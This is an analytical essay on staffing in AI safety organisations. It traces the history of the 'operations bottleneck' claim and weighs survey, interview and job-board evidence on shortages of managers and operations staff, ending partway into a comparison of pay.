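Researchers promoted to management bring technical knowledge, but they may not suit the job. A participant in Linnik and Ismaili's interviews described researchers who had become managers out of duty rather than fit, and who learned to lead people on the job, with help from outside courses and AI tools. This is one person's report. A likely reason is that, as 80,000 Hours observed, people drawn to AI safety generally want to do research, not manage someone else's. If nobody volunteers to manage, the most responsible researcher may reluctantly agree and have less time for research.

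People who choose the job give different reasons. Filan finished a PhD in AI, decided against a research career, and realised he had most enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work. In *Advice for budding research managers/coaches*, a MATS coach who dislikes doing research thinks wanting to help people is the one essential quality, because a manager can learn the rest.

*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue, 2019) examined the records of sales staff at 131 American firms. The firms tended to promote their best sellers, but teams tended to do worse under managers who had sold more before promotion. This finding may apply less to research, because a good researcher's judgement about experiments is useful to the whole team, while a seller's charm with customers may not be. It is still a reason to ask for some evidence that the person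 with the most papers can manage before promoting them.

A temporary post can supply that evidence. In *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (May 2026), a researcher who had managed six groups on a training programme recommends spending about three months as a research manager. Someone managing five groups sees five mentors work with 15 to 20 trainees, which would take more than a year if they joined projects one at a time. Meanwhile, the manager's own research stalls, and managing people can be emotionally taxing. The researcher acknowledges that the comparison is one-sided, and advises anyone without a first-author paper to write one first. The argument is about researchers' careers, but an employer could use the same three months to find out whether someone likes managing before the promotion becomes hard to reverse.

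### Evidence from universities, hospitals and companies

Amanda Goodall, a management scholar in London, has produced much of the evidence that experts make better leaders. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009), she followed 55 British universities through successive government assessments and found that, on average, a university's research improved after it appointed an accomplished scholar as its head. In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), she compared leading American hospitals in three specialties and found that those run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by professional managers. The hospital study covers only one point in time, so better hospitals may attract doctors who want to lead. In the university study, the appointment came before the improvement, but a university that is about to improve may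 find it easier to recruit a famous scholar.

University heads set strategy and influence hundreds of appointments but rarely meet junior researchers, so their job is very different from managing a team of ten. A closer match is *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017), in which Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Andrew Oswald analysed surveys of about 35,000 British and American workers. Workers were markedly more satisfied with their jobs when they had a competent boss, judged partly by whether the boss could do the worker's job. Among workers surveyed repeatedly over time, satisfaction rose when the boss's competence did, even if the worker stayed in the same job. Satisfied workers aren't necessarily more productive, and workers who like their boss may rate the boss as more competent. But satisfaction still matters to an organisation that would struggle to replace a researcher who leaves.

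Google's Project Oxygen seems to suggest the opposite. Google's staff analysts tried to find out what its best managers did differently, using performance reviews, employee surveys and interviews with high- and low-scoring managers. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that they had gathered more than 10,000 observations on over 100 variables. David Garvin's *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (2013) lists the eight behaviours they identified, with good coaching first and technical skill last.

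Technical skill did make the list, and Google's engineering managers were mostly engineers already, so the result shows only that extra technical skill adds less than good coaching among people who can already program. It doesn't show how managers with no technical skill would do. For an AI safety team, the result supports choosing the better coach when two candidates both understand the research.

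In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as setting targets, tracking results and dealing with poor performance. The scores were based on what managers did, whatever their background. The interviewers did not know how well each firm was doing, and the managers did not know that anyone was scoring their answers. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable, and more likely to survive.

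Those are correlations, but Bloom and other colleagues later ran an experiment with 17 textile firms, reported in *Does Management Matter? Evidence from India* (2013). They gave a randomly chosen group of plants five months of free consulting on basic practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control plants. The consultants could raise productivity because the plants already had people who knew how to weave cloth. An experienced manager who joins a team of capable researchers is in a similar position.

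The number doesn't apply to a small research team. The Indian firms had about 270 employees each and could count defects in a piece of cloth, while a team of ten researchers may take a year to learn whether an idea was any good. Weekly goals and a shared list of who is doing what probably help a small team, though how much is unknown, and detailed tracking could take ten people more time than it saves.

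*Healthy Business?* (Bloom, Van Reenen and two colleagues, 2020), a study of hospitals in nine countries, comes closest to testing the combination of skills. Hospitals close to universities that taught both medicine and business had better management practices and fewer deaths from heart attacks. Hospitals close to universities that taught only one of the two did not see the same benefit. Distance to a university is an indirect measure, but the result suggests that having people trained in both is better than choosing between doctors and managers. The equivalent in AI safety would be a researcher who takes management training seriously, or a manager who spends several months learning the research.

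A team of ten can often get research judgement and people management from two different people. If a senior researcher has time to judge the experiments, an experienced manager from another field can probably handle the planning, feedback and conflicts after learning the basic ideas. If the senior researcher is usually away, or the manager is the only person who reads the results, the manager needs to have done research. Google's findings apply more strongly to the first case and Goodall's to the second.

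MATS could run the most direct test so far of whether research managers need to have been researchers, because its cohorts are large and its research managers have varied backgrounds. It could assign some fellows to managers at random, then compare the fellows' ratings and later papers between managers who had done research and managers who had not. With about six fellows to a manager, each cohort would include only about 20 managers, so detecting anything but a large difference would take several cohorts.

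## Where did the claim of an operations shortage come from?

The claim that AI safety organisations cannot find enough operations staff began as a claim about effective altruism as a whole. 80,000 Hours popularised it in 2018, using a survey from the year before. Interest had faded by 2021, but the claim returned when the movement had more money to spend.

### The 2017 survey

80,000 Hours asked employers which skills they lacked and published *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) in March of that year. It ran a larger survey in August, mostly at a meeting of effective altruism leaders in Oakland, California, and published the results in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). The 38 respondents came mainly from 17 organisations. About a quarter worked at places such as MIRI and FHI, where AI was a main concern.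 Others worked on animal welfare or global health, and three worked for 80,000 Hours.

Leaders chose the skills that their own organisation needed, and then the skills that the whole movement needed. 80,000 Hours added the two counts together, so one leader could mention the same skill twice. Good judgement about what matters came first with 41 mentions, followed by management and generalist research with 33 each, and government expertise with 29. Operations had 23, the same as machine-learning expertise. Only ten leaders said that their own organisation needed more operations staff, as many as wanted administrators or experts in maths and statistics.

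Operations was therefore in the middle of the list. 80,000 Hours still drew attention to it because many organisations could not hire as many good operations and administrative staff as they wanted, and because it thought people undervalued such unglamorous work. Some of the leaders' written comments supported this. One wrote, "We desperately need top-notch operations people."

Needs like these can change quickly. A year earlier, leaders had wanted web developers and engineers, but by 2017 few of them mentioned either.

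### What leaders said a hire was worth

The survey also asked leaders to imagine that nobody could have employed a typical recent hire for another three years, and to estimate how much money their organisation would have needed to be equally well off.

For a senior hire, the average answer was $7.6 million and the median was $1.0 million. One very large answer can raise the average a lot, but it has little effect on the median, which is the middle answer.

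One very large answer in 2017 raised the average, which was $3.6 million without it. 80,000 Hours did not publish that answer, but it later reported that 24 people had replied to the question. This implies that the outlier was about $100 million, more than half of the total. The leader who gave it may have had a reason, since losing a founder could end an organisation, but the average then mostly reflects one leader's view of one person. The median, about $330,000 a year, is a better guide to what a typical leader thought. For a junior hire, the median was $250,000 over the three years.

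### From the survey to a "bottleneck"

In March 2018, 80,000 Hours published Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda's *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*. A bottleneck is the input whose scarcity most limits output. Todd and Duda argued that operations management was among the highest-impact jobs in the movement and in work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. 80,000 Hours still publishes a revised version as a career guide.

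Todd and Duda ranked operations third among the roles that leaders most often said their own organisations needed, after generalist research and management. To compare jobs, they reasonably left out broad skills, such as government expertise, and answers they did not consider roles, such as good judgement. But operations had only ten mentions, and their list does not show that it tied with maths and statistics experts.

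They also used the dollar values but acknowledged that the survey had not separated them by type of job, so they asked two managers about operations staff. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI put an excellent operations hire towards the high end of the survey results, including the multimillion-dollar values for senior staff. Kyle Scott, who hired and managed operations staff at BERI, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million. His junior figure is close to the survey's median for junior hires, but his senior figure is five times the median for senior hires.

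Two managers who hire operations staff can readily see what a good one contributes, but they are also likely to think the work is important. Snyder-Beattie supported the estimate by pointing to the grants that FHI's project managers brought in, while Scott gave figures without explaining them. 80,000 Hours called all these figures "highly approximate". Snyder-Beattie was also describing an excellent hire, who is worth more than the person an organisation would usually get.

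### Why a high value does not prove a shortage

An organisation can value an employee highly and still find them easy to replace. For example, a small charity might collapse without its only accountant, but receive 30 good applications when the accountant leaves. The survey asked about people the organisation had already found and trained. 80,000 Hours has since noted that looking for the next hire could be worth quite a bit less.

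Todd and Duda replied to a related objection, that someone else could easily do these jobs. They pointed out that leaders had already allowed for the possibility of hiring someone else. They added that a person who takes a replaceable job frees the replacement to do good elsewhere, so the figures might even be too low. The second point may be a good reason to take the job, but it is an odd argument for a shortage, because it assumes a suitable replacement was available.

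The dollar values also depend on how much an organisation needs money. If it already has enough for the next few years, an extra $1 million is of little use, and its leader may ask for a very large sum to make up for losing a colleague. In 2017, leaders rated how much a lack of talent held them back at 2.5 out of 4, and a lack of funding at only 1.2. A high value could therefore mean that the hire was excellent or that the organisation had little use for more money.

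80,000 Hours asked leaders of organisations with plenty of money and too few people why they didn't raise salaries. One guessed that paying 50% more would win over about one extra candidate in ten, but that existing staff would need a rise too, increasing total costs by about 30%. On those figures, an organisation that spends $1 million a year and makes ten job offers over three years would spend an extra $900,000 to hire about one more person.

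That would be a bargain for someone worth $7.6 million. It would roughly break even at the median value for a senior hire and lose money at the median for a junior hire. The leader also expected existing staff to become a little more productive, but that gain would be too small to change the result for junior hires. Modest salaries therefore fit the median answers fairly well, but are much harder to reconcile with the average.

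Some leaders gave other reasons. Universities limited what some of them could pay, and one worried that higher salaries would look bad to donors. Another thought that no amount of money would help, because the right people hardly existed. One said the real difficulty was learning to trust and train people who could eventually do the work. If so, an organisation could have many promising applicants while its leaders still felt short of staff. Todd and Duda agreed that operations salaries should be higher, partly because the work brings less recognition.

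### Mac Aulay's criticisms

In June 2018 Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief operating officer and then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, discussed the article on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*). She objected to the emphasis on saving researchers' time and thought the article had left out how enjoyable the work can be. Operations staff choose much of their own work, do many different things and quickly learn whether a plan has succeeded. She also thought the work prepared people better for other careers than Todd and Duda had suggested.

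She disagreed with the common belief that operations staff have to be extremely organised. She said that she was not, and that initiative and creative problem-solving mattered more. If she is right, employers who screen for organisational skills may reject people who could do the job.

None of this contradicted the claim of a shortage. Mac Aulay thought many people with the skill didn't notice it because the work felt obvious to them. She once gave two candidates the same trial task, collecting a parcel. One phoned ahead to ask about opening hours and what to bring, and finished within an hour. The other found the office closed, then returned without the right identification, and took three days. The story shows how much people can differ on a simple task, but one of the two did it well, so it is weak evidence of how rare the skill is.

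Robert Wiblin, who interviewed her, opened the episode by advertising four jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism, two of them for operations specialists. The vacancies were real, but 80,000 Hours worked closely with the centre, so besides giving career advice, it had an interest in attracting applicants.

### Operations moves to the top, then falls back

80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) had 37 respondents, most of whom replied in June 2018, three months after Todd and Duda's article. Operations had moved to first place. The table shows how many leaders named each skill.

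| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist research | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Administrators and assistants | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The number of leaders who needed operations staff for their own organisation doubled, which is better evidence than their opinion of the whole movement. Growing organisations may have reached the size at which founders could no longer handle operations themselves. But the leaders had also had three months to read that operations was a bottleneck, which could have influenced their answers. 80,000 Hours warned that the previous year's published results might have had the same effect on the answers about money. Operations also moved to first place partly because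 good judgement, the top answer in 2017, was no longer listed in the same form.

When asked what usually decided their hiring choices, leaders mentioned general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement more often than specific skills. Some of the demand for operations staff may therefore have been demand for clever people with good judgement who were willing to do operations work.

The median value of a senior hire rose from $1.0 million to $3.0 million, while the average was $7.4 million, almost the same as before. 80,000 Hours said it had little confidence in these answers. Leaders had replied quickly and not considered what else their donors could have done with the money.

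The Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours repeated the survey in the summer of 2019, and 33 of the 56 people they contacted replied. Adjusted for the different number of answers, mentions of operations had fallen by 16, more than those of any other skill. Operations now had about 25 mentions, close to its 2017 level, and ranked sixth. The organisers suggested that the movement might have begun to close the gap. They also noticed that more leaders wanted operations staff for their own organisation than thought the movement needed them, so some may have assumed that other organisations had solved the problem.

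Demand for managers stayed high. Many leaders also said that they lacked the time to manage and train new staff, a problem that hiring an accountant does not solve. One could have hired more researchers if better supervision had been available.

### Applicants who could not find a job

Some people who took the talk of shortages seriously were disappointed. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) describes a pseudonymous applicant's 20 applications in 12 months, none of which led to an offer. The jobs involved building the EA movement, supporting its organisations and reducing long-term risks. The applicant wrote that they would have chosen where to apply more carefully and looked at other careers sooner if they had known how competitive the jobs were. Readers responded with accounts of their own rejections.

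These stories show that employers could say they lacked talent while turning many people away. They do not show that there were too many operations applicants, because the stories covered many kinds of jobs and people who were hired quickly had less reason to write about it.

80,000 Hours partly changed its position in April 2019. It explained in a notice added to its survey reports that its use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that it was more useful to name the specific skills limiting progress on a specific problem. In May it added that the precise dollar values were not a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers. The career guide on operations still gives the 2017 values, including the $7.6 million average.

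### How the claim faded and came back

In *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, Eli Nathan (2021) wrote that people in the movement had largely stopped discussing operations careers by January 2021. Nathan, who had worked in operations at effective altruist organisations for a year, suggested three reasons. Organisations had managed to hire from outside the movement. Many people inside it were not interested in the work or not qualified for it. There were too few such jobs each year to justify constant discussion among more than 10,000 people.

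The small number of jobs may explain why employers and applicants both felt badly served. Suppose 20 organisations each need one operations person, and 200 people apply, which is 2% of a movement of 10,000. If only 15 of them are good enough, five jobs stay empty and 185 people are rejected. The employers would be right to report a shortage, even though applicants found the jobs almost impossible to get. Advertising the shortage to everyone would attract some good candidates but also lead to many more rejections.

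Nathan still thought that qualified applicants who shared the movement's values were scarce, but advised anyone applying to have a backup plan. These are one person's impressions, as *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* contains no count of vacancies or applicants. They are consistent, though, with 80,000 Hours' archive page *Operations at high impact organisations*, which lists several pieces from 2018 and none from 2019.

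The claim returned when the movement's funding grew quickly. In an update for 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote that this growth had made talented operations people more necessary, since organisations needed help to run and expand their projects. Money can arrive in a month, but hiring and training a team takes years, and an organisation that grows from five staff to 30 needs systems it could previously do without. The update offered no new survey of operations vacancies. The more recent evidence it cited included the 2019 survey, in which mentions of operations had fallen more than those of any other skill.

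The reasoning also depended on continued funding. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the movement lost one of its largest donors, the exchange's founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Organisations that had planned to expand had to find other funding, which weakened the argument for hiring operations staff ahead of growth. The current guide still cites the funding growth of 2021 and 2022.

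Surveys of the movement's leaders continued but remained small. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran one with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Twenty-five people from a meeting of the movement's coordinators responded, and only seven of the other organisations contacted replied. The interviews MATS held with AI safety employers earlier that year were more relevant to the field, but they concentrated on technical teams. They could not settle whether AI safety organisations were also short of people to run their finances, hiring and events. Interviews from 2025 and 2026 address that question more directly.

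## Are operations staff and managers in short supply now?

AI safety organisations are probably short of experienced managers and operations leaders who also know the field. There is much less evidence that they are short of junior staff, accountants or lawyers. Most of the people who have written about this since 2025 run training programmes for such staff, recruit them, or want one of the jobs. They see more hiring than anyone else, but almost none have published figures from a hiring round.

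People mean different things by a shortage. Some mean that jobs stay vacant for a long time, others that few applicants are good enough, and others that one more operations hire would add more than one more researcher. An organisation can have any of these problems without the others. If it spends eight months interviewing 20 good candidates, it has a long vacancy but no lack of applicants. If it offers half the usual salary, it may get no good applicants for a job that would add little. If it hires a finance manager within a week, it may still gain more from that person than from another researcher.

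### How long do jobs stay open?

There seem to be no published figures on how long AI safety organisations take to fill operations jobs. The closest available source, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Mzurek, 2026), counts the AI safety and security vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board labelled 43% of them as research, 19% as operations and 14% as management, and a vacancy could have several labels. The true share for operations may be nearer 15%, because the board counted strategy jobs as operations until mid-2024. Among 349 leadership posts, 52% called for management skills, 36% for operations and 9% for research.

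Employers clearly advertise many of these jobs. But in a tally of adverts, a job filled in a week counts the same as one that stayed open for a year, and many senior posts are missing because employers fill them without advertising.

The evidence of long vacancies comes from 25 interviews reported in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, published later in 2026. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. Several interviewees noticed that jobs stayed unfilled for months despite hundreds of applications. Some described employers who openly preferred leaving a post empty to hiring the wrong person. One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests and a work trial.

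These are mostly applicants' accounts, and applicants rarely learn why an employer rejected them. Still, an eight-month hiring process leaves a role vacant for a long time, no matter how many good people apply.

Employers may have good reason to be slow to hire. Suppose a filled job is worth $15,000 a month more than it costs, so that taking eight months instead of two to fill it loses $90,000. If a bad hire costs $150,000, the longer search pays off only if it lowers the chance of a bad hire by at least 60 percentage points, which interviews are very unlikely to do. If a bad hire could cost $1 million, for example by ruining relations with a government, a nine-point reduction would be enough. An organisation hiring someone to negotiate with ministers can therefore justify a longer search than one hiring someone to run its events.

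### Hundreds of applicants, few of them qualified

The strongest claim of a shortage came in April 2026 with the announcement of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists. It is run by Kairos, which supports student groups, and Constellation, which has a shared workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area. The programme staff wrote that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants but only between zero and five who meet the core requirements: general competence, strong mission alignment (caring about reducing the risks from AI) and meaningful context (knowing the field's ideas, people and organisations).

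The staff based this on two years of running programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They chose not to name the employers, so outsiders cannot check the figures. They also counted only non-research jobs for which the employer wanted more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides, so a finance job at the same employer would not have counted. The figure of zero to five therefore covers only soft operations jobs for which employers chose to ask for rare knowledge.

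Other employers have had less trouble finding candidates. One organisation in *New talent is coming to AI safety* received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. But some applicants were weaker than their applications suggested. One recruiter spoke to applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

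Both figures could be correct for the same applicants. Suppose a training organisation advertises for a programme manager and 300 people apply. Sixty have the right skills on paper, and 30 of those do well on a work test. Half of those 30 care about the mission, which leaves 15. One in five of them knows the field well enough to choose mentors without help, which leaves three. The employer has rejected 297 people, and if all three take other jobs, the post stays empty.

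The result depends heavily on what the employer counts as qualified:

| What the employer requires | Qualified applicants out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Skills, commitment and knowledge of the field | 3 |
| Skills and knowledge of the field | 6 |
| Skills and commitment | 15 |
| Skills only | 30 |

These numbers are invented, and real requirements overlap. Someone who has spent a year reading about AI risk probably cares about it, so dropping the commitment requirement alone would add fewer people than the table suggests. The knowledge requirement makes the biggest difference because so few applicants meet it. An employer with 15 skilled and committed applicants lacks only someone to teach them if a newcomer can learn enough in six weeks, but has a real shortage if it takes two years. People in the field disagree about which estimate is closer.

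Application totals overstate the number of candidates when the same people apply to several employers. If five similar organisations advertise in the same month, 300 people who apply to all five produce 1,500 applications.

### Seven employers with different problems

In the spring 2026 interview study whose participants disagreed about research managers, two interviewers asked employers directly whether they were short of generalists. They contacted about 20 organisations and heard back from 12, but their findings rest on only seven respondents, few of them at technical research organisations.

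Several respondents said that open hiring rounds brought in too few applications, which seems to conflict with accounts of rounds that drew hundreds. The difference may arise because little-known organisations attract fewer applicants. A respondent who matched candidates with employers said about half of the jobs they handled each year were close to operations. But the leader of a small, established research organisation said that hiring operations staff was not among its main problems, and that a referral had solved its latest hiring difficulty.

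There may be many more leaders like this one, because people with no trouble hiring have less reason to agree to an interview about it. But an employer that hires through a referral can miss a shortage, because the new hire may have left a vacancy at another AI safety organisation.

Both interviewers were trying to move into these jobs and had begun with the idea of creating a fellowship for generalists. They acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a gap. They also left open whether the whole field has a lasting shortage or whether individual organisations run short temporarily when someone leaves.

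### What do the fellowship numbers prove?

To support their case, the Generator Residency's staff estimated that about 20 research programmes would train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while about seven programmes for other work would train around 300.

This means 12 to 15 non-research fellows for every 100 research fellows. The same staff estimate that the field already employs a few hundred non-research workers and a few thousand researchers, or roughly ten for every 100. On these figures, the field trains the two groups in about the same proportion as it employs them. But the employment estimate is too rough to show a small gap between the two proportions. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 500 and "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, there could be from four to 25 non-research workers per 100 researchers.

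The 300 also include journalists, start-up founders, student organisers and people preparing for policy jobs in Washington or Brussels, so not all of them are training for operations or management. The staff estimated that only five to ten people a year get field-building jobs through the programmes meant for that work. If 300 people do non-research work and 10% leave each year, the field needs 30 replacements a year before it can grow.

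Most of those replacements could come from outside AI safety, though. Accountants, for example, train elsewhere, so the field could have plenty without training any. The small number of fellowships is more worrying for programme managers who need to know the field, because they have fewer places to learn it.

In August 2025 a young applicant who had been rejected by several fellowships made a related argument after about 30 hours of research. They counted more than 20 full-time programmes, of which only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. They argued that because people enter the field mainly through research programmes, many who now run organisations or do advocacy are using their second-best skill. They added that someone who narrowly misses a research place might be outstanding at one of those jobs.

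That is a plausible cost of selecting everyone for research. But the loss could be small if employers promote researchers who turn out to manage well. The applicant also had no data on how these people perform. The 2% acceptance rate shows that many people want to do non-research work, but not how many of them an employer would hire.

Job advertisements give a better hint of unmet demand than training places do. In Mzurek's data there were 35 to 45 operations vacancies for every 100 research vacancies, several times the estimated ratio in the workforce. A shortage of operations staff could explain this, but so could operations staff changing jobs more often, or research teams hiring their fellows without advertising. The job board also covers governments and large companies, which the workforce estimate may count differently.

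### Would one more manager add more than one more researcher?

A job can be hard to fill without being especially valuable. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 heads of leading organisations in the field described the kinds of people they struggled to hire. These included great chiefs of staff, but also Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Being hard to hire doesn't make someone the right next hire for a typical organisation.

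80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, found that senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill, including COOs, chiefs of staff, directors of operations and senior programme managers. 80,000 Hours concluded that a shortage of such people was already holding back the field's growth. That follows only if these vacancies stop organisations from hiring anyone else.

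A manager would sometimes add more than another researcher. 80,000 Hours knows of a nonprofit that planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. If each new manager can look after seven people, the 40 new staff would be five managers and 35 others. If the nonprofit finds only two managers, it has room for 14 of the 35, so each missing manager means seven fewer other hires. A researcher who turns down the nonprofit leaves it one hire short. But at an organisation that already has five managers and plans to stay at 40 staff, a sixth manager would have nobody to manage, and another researcher would probably add more.

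The scarcity of candidates can also matter more than the value of the job. Suppose an organisation values a researcher at $300,000 a year and the runner-up is 90% as valuable. If the first choice takes another job, the organisation loses $30,000 a year. If it values a programme manager at $200,000 a year but has no runner-up, losing that person costs it the full $200,000. For someone who could do either job, the less valuable one may therefore be the better choice.

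The applicant who counted the fellowships relied on a 2024 survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who rated leadership, policy expertise and media skills as the most valuable to recruit for. These ratings are direct evidence of the value of another hire, but the leaders were rating skills for the whole movement, including its work on animals and global health. A reader with hiring experience disputed the applicant's view that the top seven skills were all forms of management or communication, pointing out that strategy and government expertise are neither.

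The highest figures come from funders. Coefficient Giving expected its teams for AI and pandemic risks to give out around $1 billion in 2026. It said its biggest constraint was people, not funding, and it was looking for at least ten more grantmakers and senior generalists that spring. It also said each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for applicants to its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year.

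A new grantmaker adds less value than the amount they move, because colleagues would have made some of the grants without them, probably starting with the best ones. If $20 million of the $30 million would have gone out anyway, and the other $10 million does half as much good per dollar as the average grant, the hire adds the equivalent of $5 million. That is still a lot for one employee, but it is a sixth of the advertised figure. It is also weak evidence about the value of operations managers, who do a different job.

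Additional grantmakers also need projects to fund. Coefficient Giving wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (December 2025) that it had received no promising applications for most of the activities it wanted to support. By that account, founders are the scarcest people.

Technical organisations seem to have a different shortage. Teichman's interviews for MATS in late 2025 pointed to a lack of senior researchers who could supervise juniors, which an operations hire would only partly relieve. The Generator Residency's staff said that the field was getting less from each additional researcher, especially outside the top 10%, but they did not claim that a generalist has more impact than a researcher. These views are compatible, because a growing organisation probably gains more from a good manager than from another junior researcher, but may gain most from a senior researcher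 who can supervise several juniors.

### Why hasn't pay closed the gap?

Employers who badly need managers could offer more money. 80,000 Hours reports that salaries at AI safety organisations have risen and are often good by nonprofit standards, but that experienced managers can usually earn more elsewhere. Some employers do pay well, such as 80,000 Hours (2026), which offered £112,000 to £130,000 in August 2026 for someone in London to run its candidate database.

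Higher pay works poorly when few applicants know the field. Suppose a better salary brings another 300 applicants to the programme manager job. They are as skilled and committed as the first 300, but only 4% of their final 15 know the field, compared with 20% for the first group. The employer reads twice as many applications and gains, on average, 0.6 qualified candidates.

Pay might do more for people who already have the knowledge. Organisers of student AI safety groups would be natural candidates for programme jobs, but according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, most want to be researchers, partly because technical jobs often pay better. Matching research salaries could persuade some of them to take programme jobs instead. There appears to be no published case of an employer testing this.

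Employers may also fail to recognise good candidates. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists in June 2026, commented on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) that success in these roles can be particularly hard to demonstrate. A manager whose team worked well has little to show in an application compared with a researcher who has written a paper. In the August notice, 80,000 Hours said that about half of the people hired through its searches had never been in its database. If so, some qualified people are outside the networks that recruiters know best, and employers could find them by searching better, without raising salaries.

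Organisations could instead hire people who are not ready and train them. In February 2026 a critic asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why organisations with money and strong applicants did not create more jobs. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that many applicants with great credentials lacked the particular skills and context needed, and that organisations had limited capacity to manage more people. The critic answered that technology companies had hired and trained less polished applicants when they needed staff urgently during the pandemic, and that organisations with equally urgent problems would do the same.

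Barnes's answer is convincing for a nonprofit of ten people, where the person who would train the newcomer may be the executive director. But it does not explain why a well-funded field has not spent more on training managers, which the critic also asked. Some organisations have started to do so. According to 80,000 Hours, many now promote early-career staff into senior posts instead of hiring from outside. One expert would accept several years' less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. Such employers deal with the shortage by asking for less experience while still requiring knowledge of the field.

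### Which jobs, and at which organisations?

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for senior staff who run operations, programmes or teams and know AI safety well. The surveys, the interviews and the Generator Residency's staff all report this shortage, although these sources partly draw on the same circle of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says employers usually have to choose between juniors who care about the mission and experienced people who do not. It also warns that much of the published evidence comes from a few organisations, notably MATS.

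It is less clear whether experience alone is enough. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours told readers who had managed and grown a team of 30 or more that they could make a big difference even without much direct experience of AI. In a later guide, it warned that even people with impressive CVs would probably need to learn about AI safety before an organisation hired them. The later advice is more realistic for a COO, who has to make decisions about strategy. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours expects employers to ask for less knowledge of AI safety from someone who will build a payroll or IT system.

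The case for a shortage of junior staff is weak. Respondents in the spring 2026 interviews thought there might be plenty of motivated juniors, and that the field lacked people with judgement built up over years. There may instead be too few jobs for junior applicants. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) lists 69 open jobs at eight organisations on one day in June, of which 6% were open to people early in their careers and 46% had senior titles. The sample is tiny and includes research jobs, so this is only weak evidence.

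Accountants and lawyers do not seem scarce across the field. Finance and legal skills each appeared in 1.2% of the vacancies in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, and Mzurek concluded that the field probably did not need to attract more people from those professions.

Nobody has good data on whether executive directors are in short supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a few organisations that had long struggled to find a leader, and notes that when a researcher reluctantly takes over, outsiders can't see the gap.

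Whether an organisation is short of staff depends as much on its growth as on the job it needs to fill. A group of five can usually rely on its founders, and a stable group of 20 may need one good referral every few years. A nonprofit that is doubling in size needs several managers at once, before it can train its own. If ten nonprofits each tried to grow from 40 to 80 staff in the same year, they would need about 50 new managers from a field with only a few hundred non-research staff. That need would shrink quickly if the expected funding did not arrive, as happened to many organisations after FTX collapsed in 2022.

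## Why is operations work valued less than research?

Leaders of AI safety organisations have said for years that they need good operations staff, yet many operations staff feel they rank below researchers. They may earn less, get less respect, or have less say in what the organisation does. Job advertisements give a fair amount of evidence on pay. There is much less evidence on respect and decisions, mostly the notes from one meeting and a few personal accounts.

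### Pay at five organisations

A fair comparison needs two jobs at the same organisation, at about the same level, advertised at about the same time. The closest match is at FAR.AI, which advertised for a *Head of Engineering (Research)* to spend 90% of the time building and managing its research team, and a *Head of People* to build the systems for hiring and looking after staff. Both jobs required at least three years of leading teams. For the head of engineering these had to be technical teams, and FAR.AI expected most candidates to have five or more years. The bottom of the salary range for the head of engineering was the top of the range for the head of people. The salaries for FAR.AI's research engineers come from the job site Jobera's list, *far.ai* (2026).

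The other organisations are harder to match. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* listed both kinds of job at Redwood Research, a nonprofit near San Francisco that studies how AI systems might act against their developers' wishes. The METR (2026) job feed listed technical jobs but no operations job in June, so the operations salary comes from a job board's copy of an earlier METR advert for a director of operations. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, advertised an engineering job within its operations team in *Security Operations Engineer*. MATS mostly supports other people's research, so the nearest comparison is between its research managers and its operations generalists. The table converts their hourly rates into yearly pay for a 40-hour week.

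| Organisation | Operations job | Research job | Research maximum is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
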